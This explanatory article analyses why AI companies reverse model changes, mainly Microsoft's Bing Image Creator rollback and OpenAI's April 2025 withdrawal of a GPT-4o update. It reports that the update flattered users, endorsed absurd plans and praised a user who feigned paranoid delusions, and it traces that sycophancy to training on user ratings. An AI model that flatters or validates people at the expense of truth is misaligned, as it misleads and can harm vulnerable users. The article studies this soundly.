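# Commercial and User Pressure in AI Model Rollbacks and Reversals

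## What a model rollback is and how to tell who caused it

A model rollback is the replacement of a deployed AI model, or of a setting that governs it, with an earlier version. The term comes from software engineering, where it means returning to the last release that worked. A rollback is one kind of reversal, a term that covers any time a company undoes a change it has made or announced, whether to a model's behavior or to who may use it. The best-known cases involve chatbots with large followings. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and that August it restored GPT-4o days after removing it. Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic roleplay in 2023 and later restored it for some users.

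In each of these cases, users complained loudly before the company changed course, but the complaints were only sometimes the cause. To tell when they were, one needs to know what a company can change, who can press it to do so, and what would count as evidence that the pressure worked.

### How a company builds and serves a model

A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, writes by calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. The numbers it uses in this calculation are called weights. Once training stops, the company can store and copy the weights like any other file.

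After a model is trained on a huge body of raw text, post-training shapes how it answers people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Engineers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then they give it prompts, score its answers, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Someone has to decide how much each signal counts. If users' approval counts for too much, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. Before release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings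 and usage with those of people on the old one.

A name such as GPT-4o covers more than one set of weights. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under that name in the year after its May 2024 launch.

An AI product has other parts besides the model's weights. The system prompt is standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message, and changing it requires no retraining. The default model is the one a user gets without choosing. A router is software that selects which model answers a given message. The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 selects a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on users' behaviour, including when they switch models manually.

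People use these models through an app or through an API, the paid interface that lets developers call a model from their own software. App users can choose only from the models the app offers that day, while developers have somewhat more control over which version they get. Developers can use a moving name, *chat-latest*, which OpenAI points at the newest model available to ChatGPT's paying users, or a name with a date in it, which stays fixed until the company withdraws it. But they can use only the fixed versions that the company chooses to publish. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the last fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, although OpenAI kept updating the model in the app after that.

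### What a company can change after release

A company has five main ways to alter what people get from a model they already use:

1. It can restore earlier weights. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this with GPT-4o in April 2025, a pace it put down to keeping the service stable. In January 2025 Microsoft had expected a similar change to an image tool to take more than three weeks.
2. It can edit the system prompt. OpenAI did this first in April 2025, late on a Sunday night, as a stopgap before the full rollback began on Monday. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company that makes the Claude models describes an edit of the opposite kind. On 16 April 2026 it told Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep answers short. The instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic took it out on 20 April.
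3. It can reroute messages, so that a different model answers while every model stays as it was. Wu records OpenAI's confirmation, in September 2025, that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever one the user had picked.
4. It can limit a feature or change a setting, such as a content filter, a cap on messages or a default. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium on 4 March 2026. It put the setting back on 7 April.
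5. It can end access, or return it. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company promises developers notice before it shuts a model down, but reserves the right to move sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Retirement, the end of access, can also be partial. In Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company explains that it retired that model on 5 January 2026 and still offers it to paying users of its app, and to developers on request.

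The technical step in a rollback is often quick. Anthropic's default was a single value in a setting, but the company took 34 days to change it back. In between, it tried startup notices and an on-screen selector, hoping that users who wanted more effort would choose it, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default after more customers complained. The episode is a fair illustration of how much a default affects users' choices.

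All five methods require control of the machines that run the model. When those machines belong to the company, users can ask for a change and a court or regulator may be able to demand one, but the company's own staff have to make it. Sometimes a second company has part of this control. Microsoft, for example, builds OpenAI's models into its own products and chooses which version to run there. If a developer publishes its weights for download, it can't recall them, and anyone with a copy can keep running the old version.

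### Why a stored version is an unusual means of correction

Nobody can restore a ministry or a firm to the state it was in last month. Some of the staff have left, the rest remember what happened, and the letters have been sent. A minister can repeal a rule, but the department has already worked under it. There is also no copy of the ministry that never had the rule, so anyone who wants to know what the rule did has to find a comparable country or period and argue about whether it is comparable.

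A model's weights do not change with use, so if someone has kept the file from before an update, the company can run the old and new versions side by side on the same questions. Anthropic ran a similar controlled experiment when it investigated the complaints about Claude Code. Its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests than before, and one test showed a 3% drop from the instruction about length.

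Restoring old weights does not restore the old service if the filters, router or system prompt have changed since. A rollback also cannot undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. Someone must have kept the weights and must pay for the machines to run them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a low-cost step. Offering those models to the public costs more, because cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. A company may therefore be able to bring a model back but have a financial reason to refuse. Private firms currently hold the power to make this decision for models on their servers, though people disagree about whether they should.

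### Exit and voice

People outside the company cannot restore a model themselves, so they have to put pressure on the company. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this kind of pressure in 1970. When a service gets worse, its customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose.

Users can threaten to leave an AI service more easily than they can leave it. Wu draws on research on online brokers and data portability to argue that switching costs lock people in, and adds that a rival AI model is no real alternative if the habits a person has built around the old one do not carry over. Cancelling a subscription takes a minute, but rebuilding months of prompts and routines takes longer, and a user who valued one model's manner may not find it anywhere else. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model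 that still feels human*, reviews earlier studies of protests against social media platforms and finds that collective protest is more likely under three conditions, all of which can apply to a chatbot: the company decides alone, it offers few real channels for complaint, and leaving is costly because work or community depends on the platform.

Outsiders can see users complain (voice) more easily than they can see users leave (exit). Complaints appear in posts, petitions and press coverage, while departures show up in company figures that outsiders seldom see, such as cancelled subscriptions and daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day. Journalists and researchers can count posts, so they may easily give complaints too much credit for a rollback. The company might have acted on a fall in usage that nobody outside knew about, or ignored a hashtag campaign for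 months because usage kept rising.

Companies also face pressure from people other than customers. A regulator can fine a company or ban its product, and a court can order damages. Business partners can withdraw, and employees can resign or talk to reporters. Any of them may want the opposite of what users want.

### Testing a claim about cause

Four questions apply to every reversal:

- Who objected, and to what?
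- What could they do to the company if it refused?
- What did the model do before the change, and what did it do afterwards?
- What evidence connects the objection to the change?

The hardest part is usually showing what caused the rollback. Timing is the weakest evidence. If complaints peak on Monday and the company reverses the change on Thursday, the complaints may have caused the reversal, or the company's own monitoring may have caught the same fault in those three days. Company statements are stronger evidence, although a firm has good reason to credit "feedback" rather than, say, legal advice or running costs. A statement deserves more trust when it embarrasses the company, for example by admitting that its own tests missed the problem. Staff testimony can reveal what the official account leaves out, but one employee sees only part of a decision and may have a grievance. Internal documents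 from the time are better still, because people wrote them before they had to explain the decision publicly. They tend to surface through lawsuits and investigations, so most cases have none.

Comparison with protests that failed is arguably the best evidence, where a fair comparison exists, because the other kinds of evidence concern a single decision. If users protested just as loudly against another change and the company kept it, loud protest cannot fully explain the rollback, and one can look for what differed between the two cases. But no two protests are the same, and failed ones get less press coverage.

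A reversal can also have several sufficient causes. Suppose a new model annoys users, costs more to run than the old one and gives bad medical advice, and any one of these alone would have led managers to withdraw it. Under the ordinary test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it. The reversal would have happened even if any one of the three had been absent, so the test leads to the absurd conclusion that nothing caused it.

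Anthropic had a similar problem with three separate changes it made to Claude Code between early March and mid-April 2026. Two of the changes overlapped, and each affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says that it struggled at first to tell the reports from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not reproduce the faults. It eventually identified the causes because engineers can remove changes from software and test it again. Nobody can rerun a management decision without the complaints, so often the most one can say is that pressure was probably enough by itself to cause the decision, that it contributed, or that it coincided with another sufficient cause.

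The direction of a change also needs a definition, since "better" depends on who is judging. Changes can be placed on two separate scales. One runs from more restricted to less restricted, and covers what the model will do and who may use it. The other runs from less pleasing to more pleasing, and covers how far the model gives users responses they enjoy, such as agreement, warmth or a picture they like. A model can move on one scale without moving on the other. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback made GPT-4o less flattering, and nothing in the company's account suggests that it also made the model refuse more requests. Neither scale has a safe end. A pleasing answer may simply be a good answer, and is sycophantic only when it sacrifices truth or the user's interests to please.

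### A small case: Bing Image Creator, January 2025

Microsoft's return to an older image model is a convenient test of the method because the stakes were low and a named executive discussed the decision in public. Bing Image Creator, which turns written descriptions into pictures, ran on OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. On 18 December 2024, Microsoft announced a newer version called PR16 in *Bringing more magic to Bing Image Creator*, saying it would make images "twice as fast as before with higher quality".

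Users disagreed, and by the next day Windows Latest (2024), a news site that covers Microsoft, had gathered complaints from Reddit about lifeless faces, worse lighting and missing detail. One user claimed to have compared thousands of portraits. People also objected to the filters because asking for an anime character with "short black hair" could set off a content warning.

These users had little power over Microsoft beyond leaving, and a few did. Windows Central's *Microsoft backtracks DALL-E 3 AI's 'PR16' upgrade after backlash* quotes one who had moved to ChatGPT and another who had stopped using Bing for a few weeks. It is unclear how many others left. Microsoft had some reason to worry, since by its own account image generation was one of the main things that drew its users to AI, and Bing was a distant second to Google in search.

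Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, announced the return to the previous version, PR13, in a post on X. Tarantola (2025), in *Microsoft nixes its Dall-E upgrade after image quality complaints*, places the announcement on a Tuesday, which would be 7 January 2025. The copy embedded by the technology site Neowin is dated 8 January, a difference that time zones would explain. According to the text in Goodwin's *Microsoft reverts Bing Image Creator update amid complaints*, Ribas wrote that Microsoft had reproduced some of the reported problems and would go back to PR13 until it could fix them. All paying "Pro" users already had the old version, as did about a quarter of the requests that used boosts, the credits that speed up a picture. The rollback had begun more than a week earlier and would take another two to three weeks, so Microsoft started it around the end of December, within a fortnight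 of announcing the update, and expected to finish between about 21 and 28 January.

It is somewhat unclear what Microsoft's own measurements had shown. Tarantola reports Ribas's claim that internal benchmarks had found PR16's images "a bit better on average" than PR13's, and Neowin repeats the phrase. But ITdaily's *Microsoft scales back upgrade Bing AI Image Creator after quality loss* gives the claim as an expectation, that quality "should be slightly better than before". None of the three gives a score or describes the test. Microsoft probably ran a comparison and found a small gain. That would not show that the users were wrong, because an average can rise while one kind of picture gets worse. In a hypothetical test where a quarter of the prompts asked for realistic portraits, if those scores fell eight points and the rest rose three, the average would still rise by a quarter of a point.

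There is decent evidence that the complaints caused the rollback. The timing fits, and Ribas thanked users for their feedback while admitting faults in an upgrade his company had advertised as an improvement. If the internal benchmarks did favour PR16, it is hard to see what else would have alerted Microsoft. No leaked document or staff account adds to this evidence. Ribas's post suggests that the complaints led engineers to investigate and that they found something wrong. It is unclear whether the complaints would have been enough if the engineers had found nothing.

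Users had protested over the same product earlier, in October 2023. Days after DALL-E 3 arrived in Bing Image Creator, people were using it to make pictures of Mickey Mouse causing the 9/11 attacks, and Microsoft tightened the filters. In Windows Central's *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days*, the site's editor found that the tool blocked prompts from its own "surprise me" button about 30% of the time, and another user had lost access after asking for a cat in a cowboy hat and boots. On 11 October, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin replied that the company was "improving the moderation system", according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*, but he did not offer to bring back the old filters.

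Both times users were angry about a sudden change to a free image tool, but Microsoft announced a return to the earlier version only in 2025. The obvious difference is that looser filters in 2023 would have put Microsoft's name on more offensive pictures, whereas going back to PR13 in 2025 only meant a slower tool. One pair of protests is weak evidence, and nobody measured whether they were equally large, but it fits the idea that users get their way more easily when giving in carries no other risk.

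After the rollback, the tool was more pleasing, at least to the people who had complained, but it is uncertain whether it was also less restricted. Windows Latest called PR13 the less restricted version in *Bing Image Creator DALL-E 3 PR16* (2025), but it also acknowledged that the fault might lie in Microsoft's implementation and not in OpenAI's model. Ribas's post did not mention filters, and OpenAI had no comment. Microsoft has since given users part of the decision. Its *Bing Image Creator adds GPT-4o alongside DALL-E3* describes a one-click switch between the two models, and its help page now lists three, including DALL-E 3.

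## How user ratings produced a flattering GPT-4o, and why it was withdrawn

Microsoft withdrew an image model that many users had disliked from the first day. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a stranger case, because the people who tried it before release preferred it to the existing version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it reached everyone. By then, users' reactions seemed to contradict that earlier preference.

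Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI and from one newspaper investigation. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025, while the rollback was finishing, and on 2 May it published a longer post about what it had missed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times that November, reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's posts are more credible because they admit mistakes, but the company chose which mistakes to admit. Some of the employees spoke anonymously, and by November five wrongful-death lawsuits had given everyone involved a reason to be careful about what they said.

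### How ratings outweighed the main signal

OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In its 2 May post, OpenAI says that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't say what the primary signal measures or how much weight any signal had.

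An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman asks whether to put her savings into a café, and the model produces two replies. The candid reply points out that her plan leaves out the rent, and the flattering one tells her that she has a gift for business. The main signal, which stands here for accuracy and usefulness, gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5. User ratings go the other way, with 0.4 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. The total score is a weighted average, so if ratings carry a share *w* of the weight:

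- candid reply: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering reply: 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two totals are equal when *w* is 0.375. If ratings carry 30% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62, and training makes replies like it more common. If ratings carry 45%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin. Raising the weight of the ratings above 37.5% is therefore enough to make training favor the flattering reply, even if nobody decides that the model should flatter people.

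In the same example, several changes that look harmless can add up. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and engineers add a signal with a weight of 0.25 that scores the two replies as users do, the new signal makes up 20% of the total and the candid reply still wins. A second such signal raises their combined share to 33%, and the candid reply wins narrowly. A third raises it to 43%, and the flattering reply wins. Engineers who tested each addition separately would have found nothing wrong. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's real changes were not all reward signals, but it fits the company's "early assessment" that changes which had looked good individually may have combined to tip the balance toward flattery.

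OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a good reason to collect ratings. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it may reward flattery. The woman with the café plan can't easily check whether an answer about her prospects is correct, but she knows at once whether it is encouraging. Ratings will mostly match accuracy on questions with an obvious right answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, but they diverge on questions about users' own ideas, health or relationships, where users have a stake in the answer and little means of testing it.

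Researchers had seen this pattern before in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after this training, perhaps because people prefer answers that affirm their own position. Those studies did not fully settle whether the reward had absorbed people's bias, the algorithm that optimizes the model against the reward had exaggerated it, or both. The paper proposes altering training so that the model agrees with users no more often than it did before, while keeping it as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

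Besides collecting thumbs ratings, ChatGPT sometimes showed users two slightly different answers and asked which they preferred. The technology site The Decoder reports that researchers collected millions of these comparisons and trained updates to GPT-4o on them. So users' preferences probably had some influence on the model before the April update gave them more.

OpenAI's two explanations seem to differ on whether its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new. On 29 April it described the ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches models to follow its principles, and said the mistake was to focus too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it described them as an additional signal that the update had introduced. The developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use of the ratings, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of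 years. Perhaps the company had previously used them in another way, such as to compare finished versions, and in April fed them directly into the reward for the first time, but neither post confirms this.

Employees gave a simpler account. They said that after the complaints, teams analyzed the April version, which staff called HH, and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's longer post lists the ratings as one of several likely contributors. It adds that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence of a broad effect. All the accounts agree that users' approval counted for too much, but they differ on whether it was the whole explanation, and only OpenAI has the data to determine that.

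### The decision to release HH

Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they picked a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those with some users. One version, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, four employees said.

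Return visits had become important at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial because staff were used to judging their work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of people who returned daily or weekly was one of the main things the product team looked at. The Decoder says return rates became the decisive measures of success. The Times's reporting better supports calling them important in general, although it does conclude that performance metrics won the argument about HH.

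OpenAI says that its offline tests, in which staff run the model on a prepared set of questions, generally looked good, including the ones on behavior. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, who try to get dangerous help out of the model, whereas sycophancy harms well-meaning users who believe what the model tells them. OpenAI did test answers to high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. It also had tests for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but it had used these more to follow progress than to block a launch. None of the tests in its release process measured sycophancy.

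That gap is hard to excuse. The company's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued that OpenAI didn't know the model was violating the company's goals because it hadn't run the right tests. He also asked what those tests would have shown.

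The A/B test could not catch the flattery, because the user ratings it compared included thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well on such a test, whether by being right or by being agreeable. More test users would not have helped, because the problem was what the test measured. This kind of A/B test is still good at catching an update that annoys people immediately.

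In the remaining check, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check", experienced model designers spend time talking to a new version. The two accounts differ most about this check. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

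Both accounts could be literally true, since a team can discuss sycophancy in a chat channel without naming it in a formal test report. But they differ on what the people who approved the launch seem to have known. On OpenAI's account, managers overruled a vague unease. If the employees are right, specialists had correctly diagnosed the fault before the company released the model. The newspaper doesn't report who read the channel, so it's unclear whether the diagnosis reached the people who made the decision. I'm inclined to believe the employees that the channel existed, since three of them described it and OpenAI's wording doesn't rule it out.

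OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when the other results were good. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. The decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because a company that let a few designers' taste overrule thousands of users would often release worse products, and many people feel that an unfamiliar version is slightly off for no good reason. But here the designers' objection was that users' approval was a bad guide to the quality of HH, so more evidence of approval did not answer it.

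### From release to rollback

OpenAI dates the rollout and the rollback to the day, and press reports made at the time fill in most of the rest:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI begins the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April.** The rollout is complete. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, writes on X that the update has "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention "subtle changes" that make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations.
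- **Saturday 26 April.** The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Altman's admission that the model still "glazes too much", which is slang for flattering people, and his promise of a fix.
- **Sunday 27 April.** Altman says that the last couple of updates have made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post that Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates to that day. Late that night staff edit the system prompt.
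- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI starts to restore the previous version. Teams meet in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what went wrong.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** Altman announces that the rollback is complete for free users and says that paying users should follow later in the day, as Fortune reported. OpenAI publishes its first explanation.

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) dates the first wave of complaints to that weekend. Most complaints took the form of screenshots. VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. When another user asked mockingly about a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, when one person pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity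 and self-trust. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots for this kind of behavior, reports that many users found the flattery so excessive that they could not use the model.

The critics included Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, who warned that a model tuned to please people becomes unable to disagree with them when it should. Clement Delangue, head of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, reposted concerns about psychological manipulation.

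OpenAI and the New York Times also describe the withdrawal differently. The newspaper reports that vocal users hated HH from the start and that the company had decided to drop it by Sunday. OpenAI writes that it spent two days monitoring usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations, and that the rollback began on Monday. The dates are compatible if managers decided on Sunday and engineers began the next day. Altman's post on Sunday promised only "fixes", some that day and some that week, so he may still have hoped to keep the update. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since OpenAI presents the complaints as one input to its monitoring, while the newspaper treats them as the reason for acting.

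In its apology, OpenAI says it did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. But Altman had announced it to his followers the day it was released, and praised its personality. OpenAI also admits that its release notes said too little about what had changed, which is easier to accept. Users who read the 25 April entry would have expected a model that remembered things better, was good at science and had a slightly different manner.

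The system prompt was a quick but weak remedy. Mikhail Parakhin, by then a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that new instructions will not remove sycophancy that training has put into a model's weights. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, made a similar point in a Reddit Q&A after the rollback, saying that system prompts are too blunt for teaching a model something as subtle as polite disagreement.

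OpenAI could also roll back the model without knowing what had caused the flattery. According to the employees, the war room started investigating on the day the restoration began. If OpenAI had not kept the older weights, it would have had to diagnose the fault, retrain the model and test the result before users had a lasting fix.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that it had returned them to an earlier version with more balanced behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, released in late March. This matches OpenAI's release notes, which describe a 27 March update that made GPT-4o more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative", better at following instructions and cleaner in its code. People had liked GG too. Willison (2025) noted on the day of the update that it had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by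 people's votes between pairs of answers.

By Altman's own account, GG was also too flattering, since he had complained about the last couple of updates and GG was the one before HH. OpenAI could have returned to one of several earlier versions of GPT-4o, but according to the newspaper, it did not want to lose GG's gains over them in mathematics, science and coding. Both GG's coding ability and its flattering manner came from the same weights, so OpenAI could not have removed the flattery and kept the coding ability without further training.

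In the system card (a company's report on a model's safety tests) that it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI says it also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. It adds that such changes affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

The GPT-5 system card contains the best available measurement of how flattering the restored model was. OpenAI gave its most recent GPT-4o and the fast model in GPT-5 a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and August, an edit to its system instructions, so the model tested was probably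 the restored version. The system card has no score for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't tell from it how much the rollback reduced sycophancy, but the results suggest that plenty remained.

The trouble began before HH and continued after April's rollback, which left GG as the default for hundreds of millions of people until August. In March, Altman and other executives had received a run of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't match each case to a version of the model, so the figure is not a count of harm done by GG.

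### Whose pressure counted

Users in the A/B test pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, mostly without knowing it, by preferring some answers to others and by coming back the next day. Users who posted screenshots later pushed it back, deliberately and in public.

OpenAI first attributed the disagreement between the two groups to its focus on short-term feedback, saying it had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this view, the same person might enjoy compliments at first and tire of them within days, so a longer test would have caught the problem. Another possibility is that most users mildly liked HH and a minority strongly disliked it. Jang's remarks offer some support for this. She said that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-heavy version, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting. If she was right, a longer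 test of average satisfaction might have favored HH just as clearly.

The report that HH's users were more likely to return daily counts against the explanation about time, because people who are tired of a chatbot tend to use it less. It doesn't do so decisively, since OpenAI hasn't said how long the test ran. Still, some of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe came back for many hours a day for weeks rather than tiring of the flattery. OpenAI's promise to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" helps only if users eventually become dissatisfied, and someone who is becoming dependent on the model may stay satisfied while becoming worse off.

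The complaints succeeded even though the complainers had little economic power. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, there is no report that usage fell that weekend, and the test results suggested that HH would raise it. In Hirschman's terms, voice worked without any visible exit. The complainers embarrassed the company with examples that anybody could understand in a few seconds. These were hard to dismiss as a matter of taste because HH plainly violated a standard that OpenAI had written down.

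The strongest evidence that the complaints mattered is that Model Behavior's staff had raised essentially the same objection inside the company before launch and been overruled, yet OpenAI accepted it by Sunday. The model had not changed, and the obvious difference was that the public was now objecting too. This isn't a clean comparison, because by then OpenAI had also seen vastly more people use HH than in the test, and its own monitoring may have been alarming. By the day after the rollout was complete, Altman had also admitted to excessive glazing and promised a fix, so he might well have softened the model anyway. My best guess is that OpenAI would eventually have fixed the flattery without a protest, but that the protest led it to withdraw the whole update within days, despite the embarrassment, instead of adjusting the next one.

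In a smaller case, OpenAI rolled back a new version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. In its release notes, OpenAI attributed the rollback to a rise in content flags detected by automated monitoring and mentioned no public protest. It had no such monitoring for sycophancy, which users' complaints had brought to its attention in April.

Users forced a withdrawal only in an extreme case. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies risks from advanced AI, wrote at the time that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that a future model could flatter people too skillfully for them to notice. GG is some evidence for this. The chief executive described it as too sycophantic as well, yet it had been the default for four weeks without users forcing a withdrawal.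 A chatbot that is slightly too encouraging about a reasonable plan is much harder to catch than one that calls a soggy cereal café promising, and each user sees only their own conversations.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

In the two posts, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to its testers' judgment. It said it would announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first in an opt-in "alpha" phase. It also promised to give users a choice of personalities and look for "democratic" ways for the public to influence how the model behaves.

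OpenAI kept some of these promises fairly clearly. By late November 2025 users could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The September 2025 revision of the Model Spec incorporated public input from OpenAI's Collective Alignment process, although OpenAI did not say in the release note how much the input changed. The release notes up to August 2026 don't mention an opt-in alpha phase, but they might not record one, and OpenAI had said it planned this only "in some cases".

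OpenAI's record on communicating model changes is mixed. Its release notes now describe small adjustments, including a January 2026 edit to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 more conversational and a March update that cut down on teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…". But OpenAI's reduction of GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 appears only in an entry dated 4 February, where the company also admits that the change lowered one setting by accident. The notes for the everyday chat models in February, March and May 2026 list no known limitations, although OpenAI had said it would include them with incremental updates.

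OpenAI had not measured sycophancy before releasing the GPT-4o update in April, but by August it had trained GPT-5 using sycophancy scores for the model's answers as a reward signal. A model trained on a score will tend to do well on that score, and the GPT-5 system card doesn't explain how far the published test differed from the one used in training. The measurements on live conversations are a better check, though OpenAI made them itself and called them preliminary.

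Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 comparison by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had previously worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

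After GPT-5's release, OpenAI made the model warmer in response to feedback that it was too formal, and tested the change for sycophancy. In a notice reproduced in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy over the previous GPT-5 personality. It had run no such test before releasing a warmer model in April. The forum user who posted the notice was still annoyed that "Great question!" had begun to appear where it hadn't before.

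OpenAI's promise to block launches over model behavior is its most important and the hardest to assess, because a blocked launch leaves little public trace. On 3 October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI claimed in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about distress by 65 to 80%. It then built the tests needed for such a decision into its standard review before release, covering mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it).

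A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave results on those tests for the new, "more conversational" GPT-5.1 Instant and the October model it replaced. The share of acceptable answers fell from 94.4% to 88.3% on mental health and from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance. OpenAI called these slight regressions and released the model on 12 November, but the share of unacceptable answers had roughly doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

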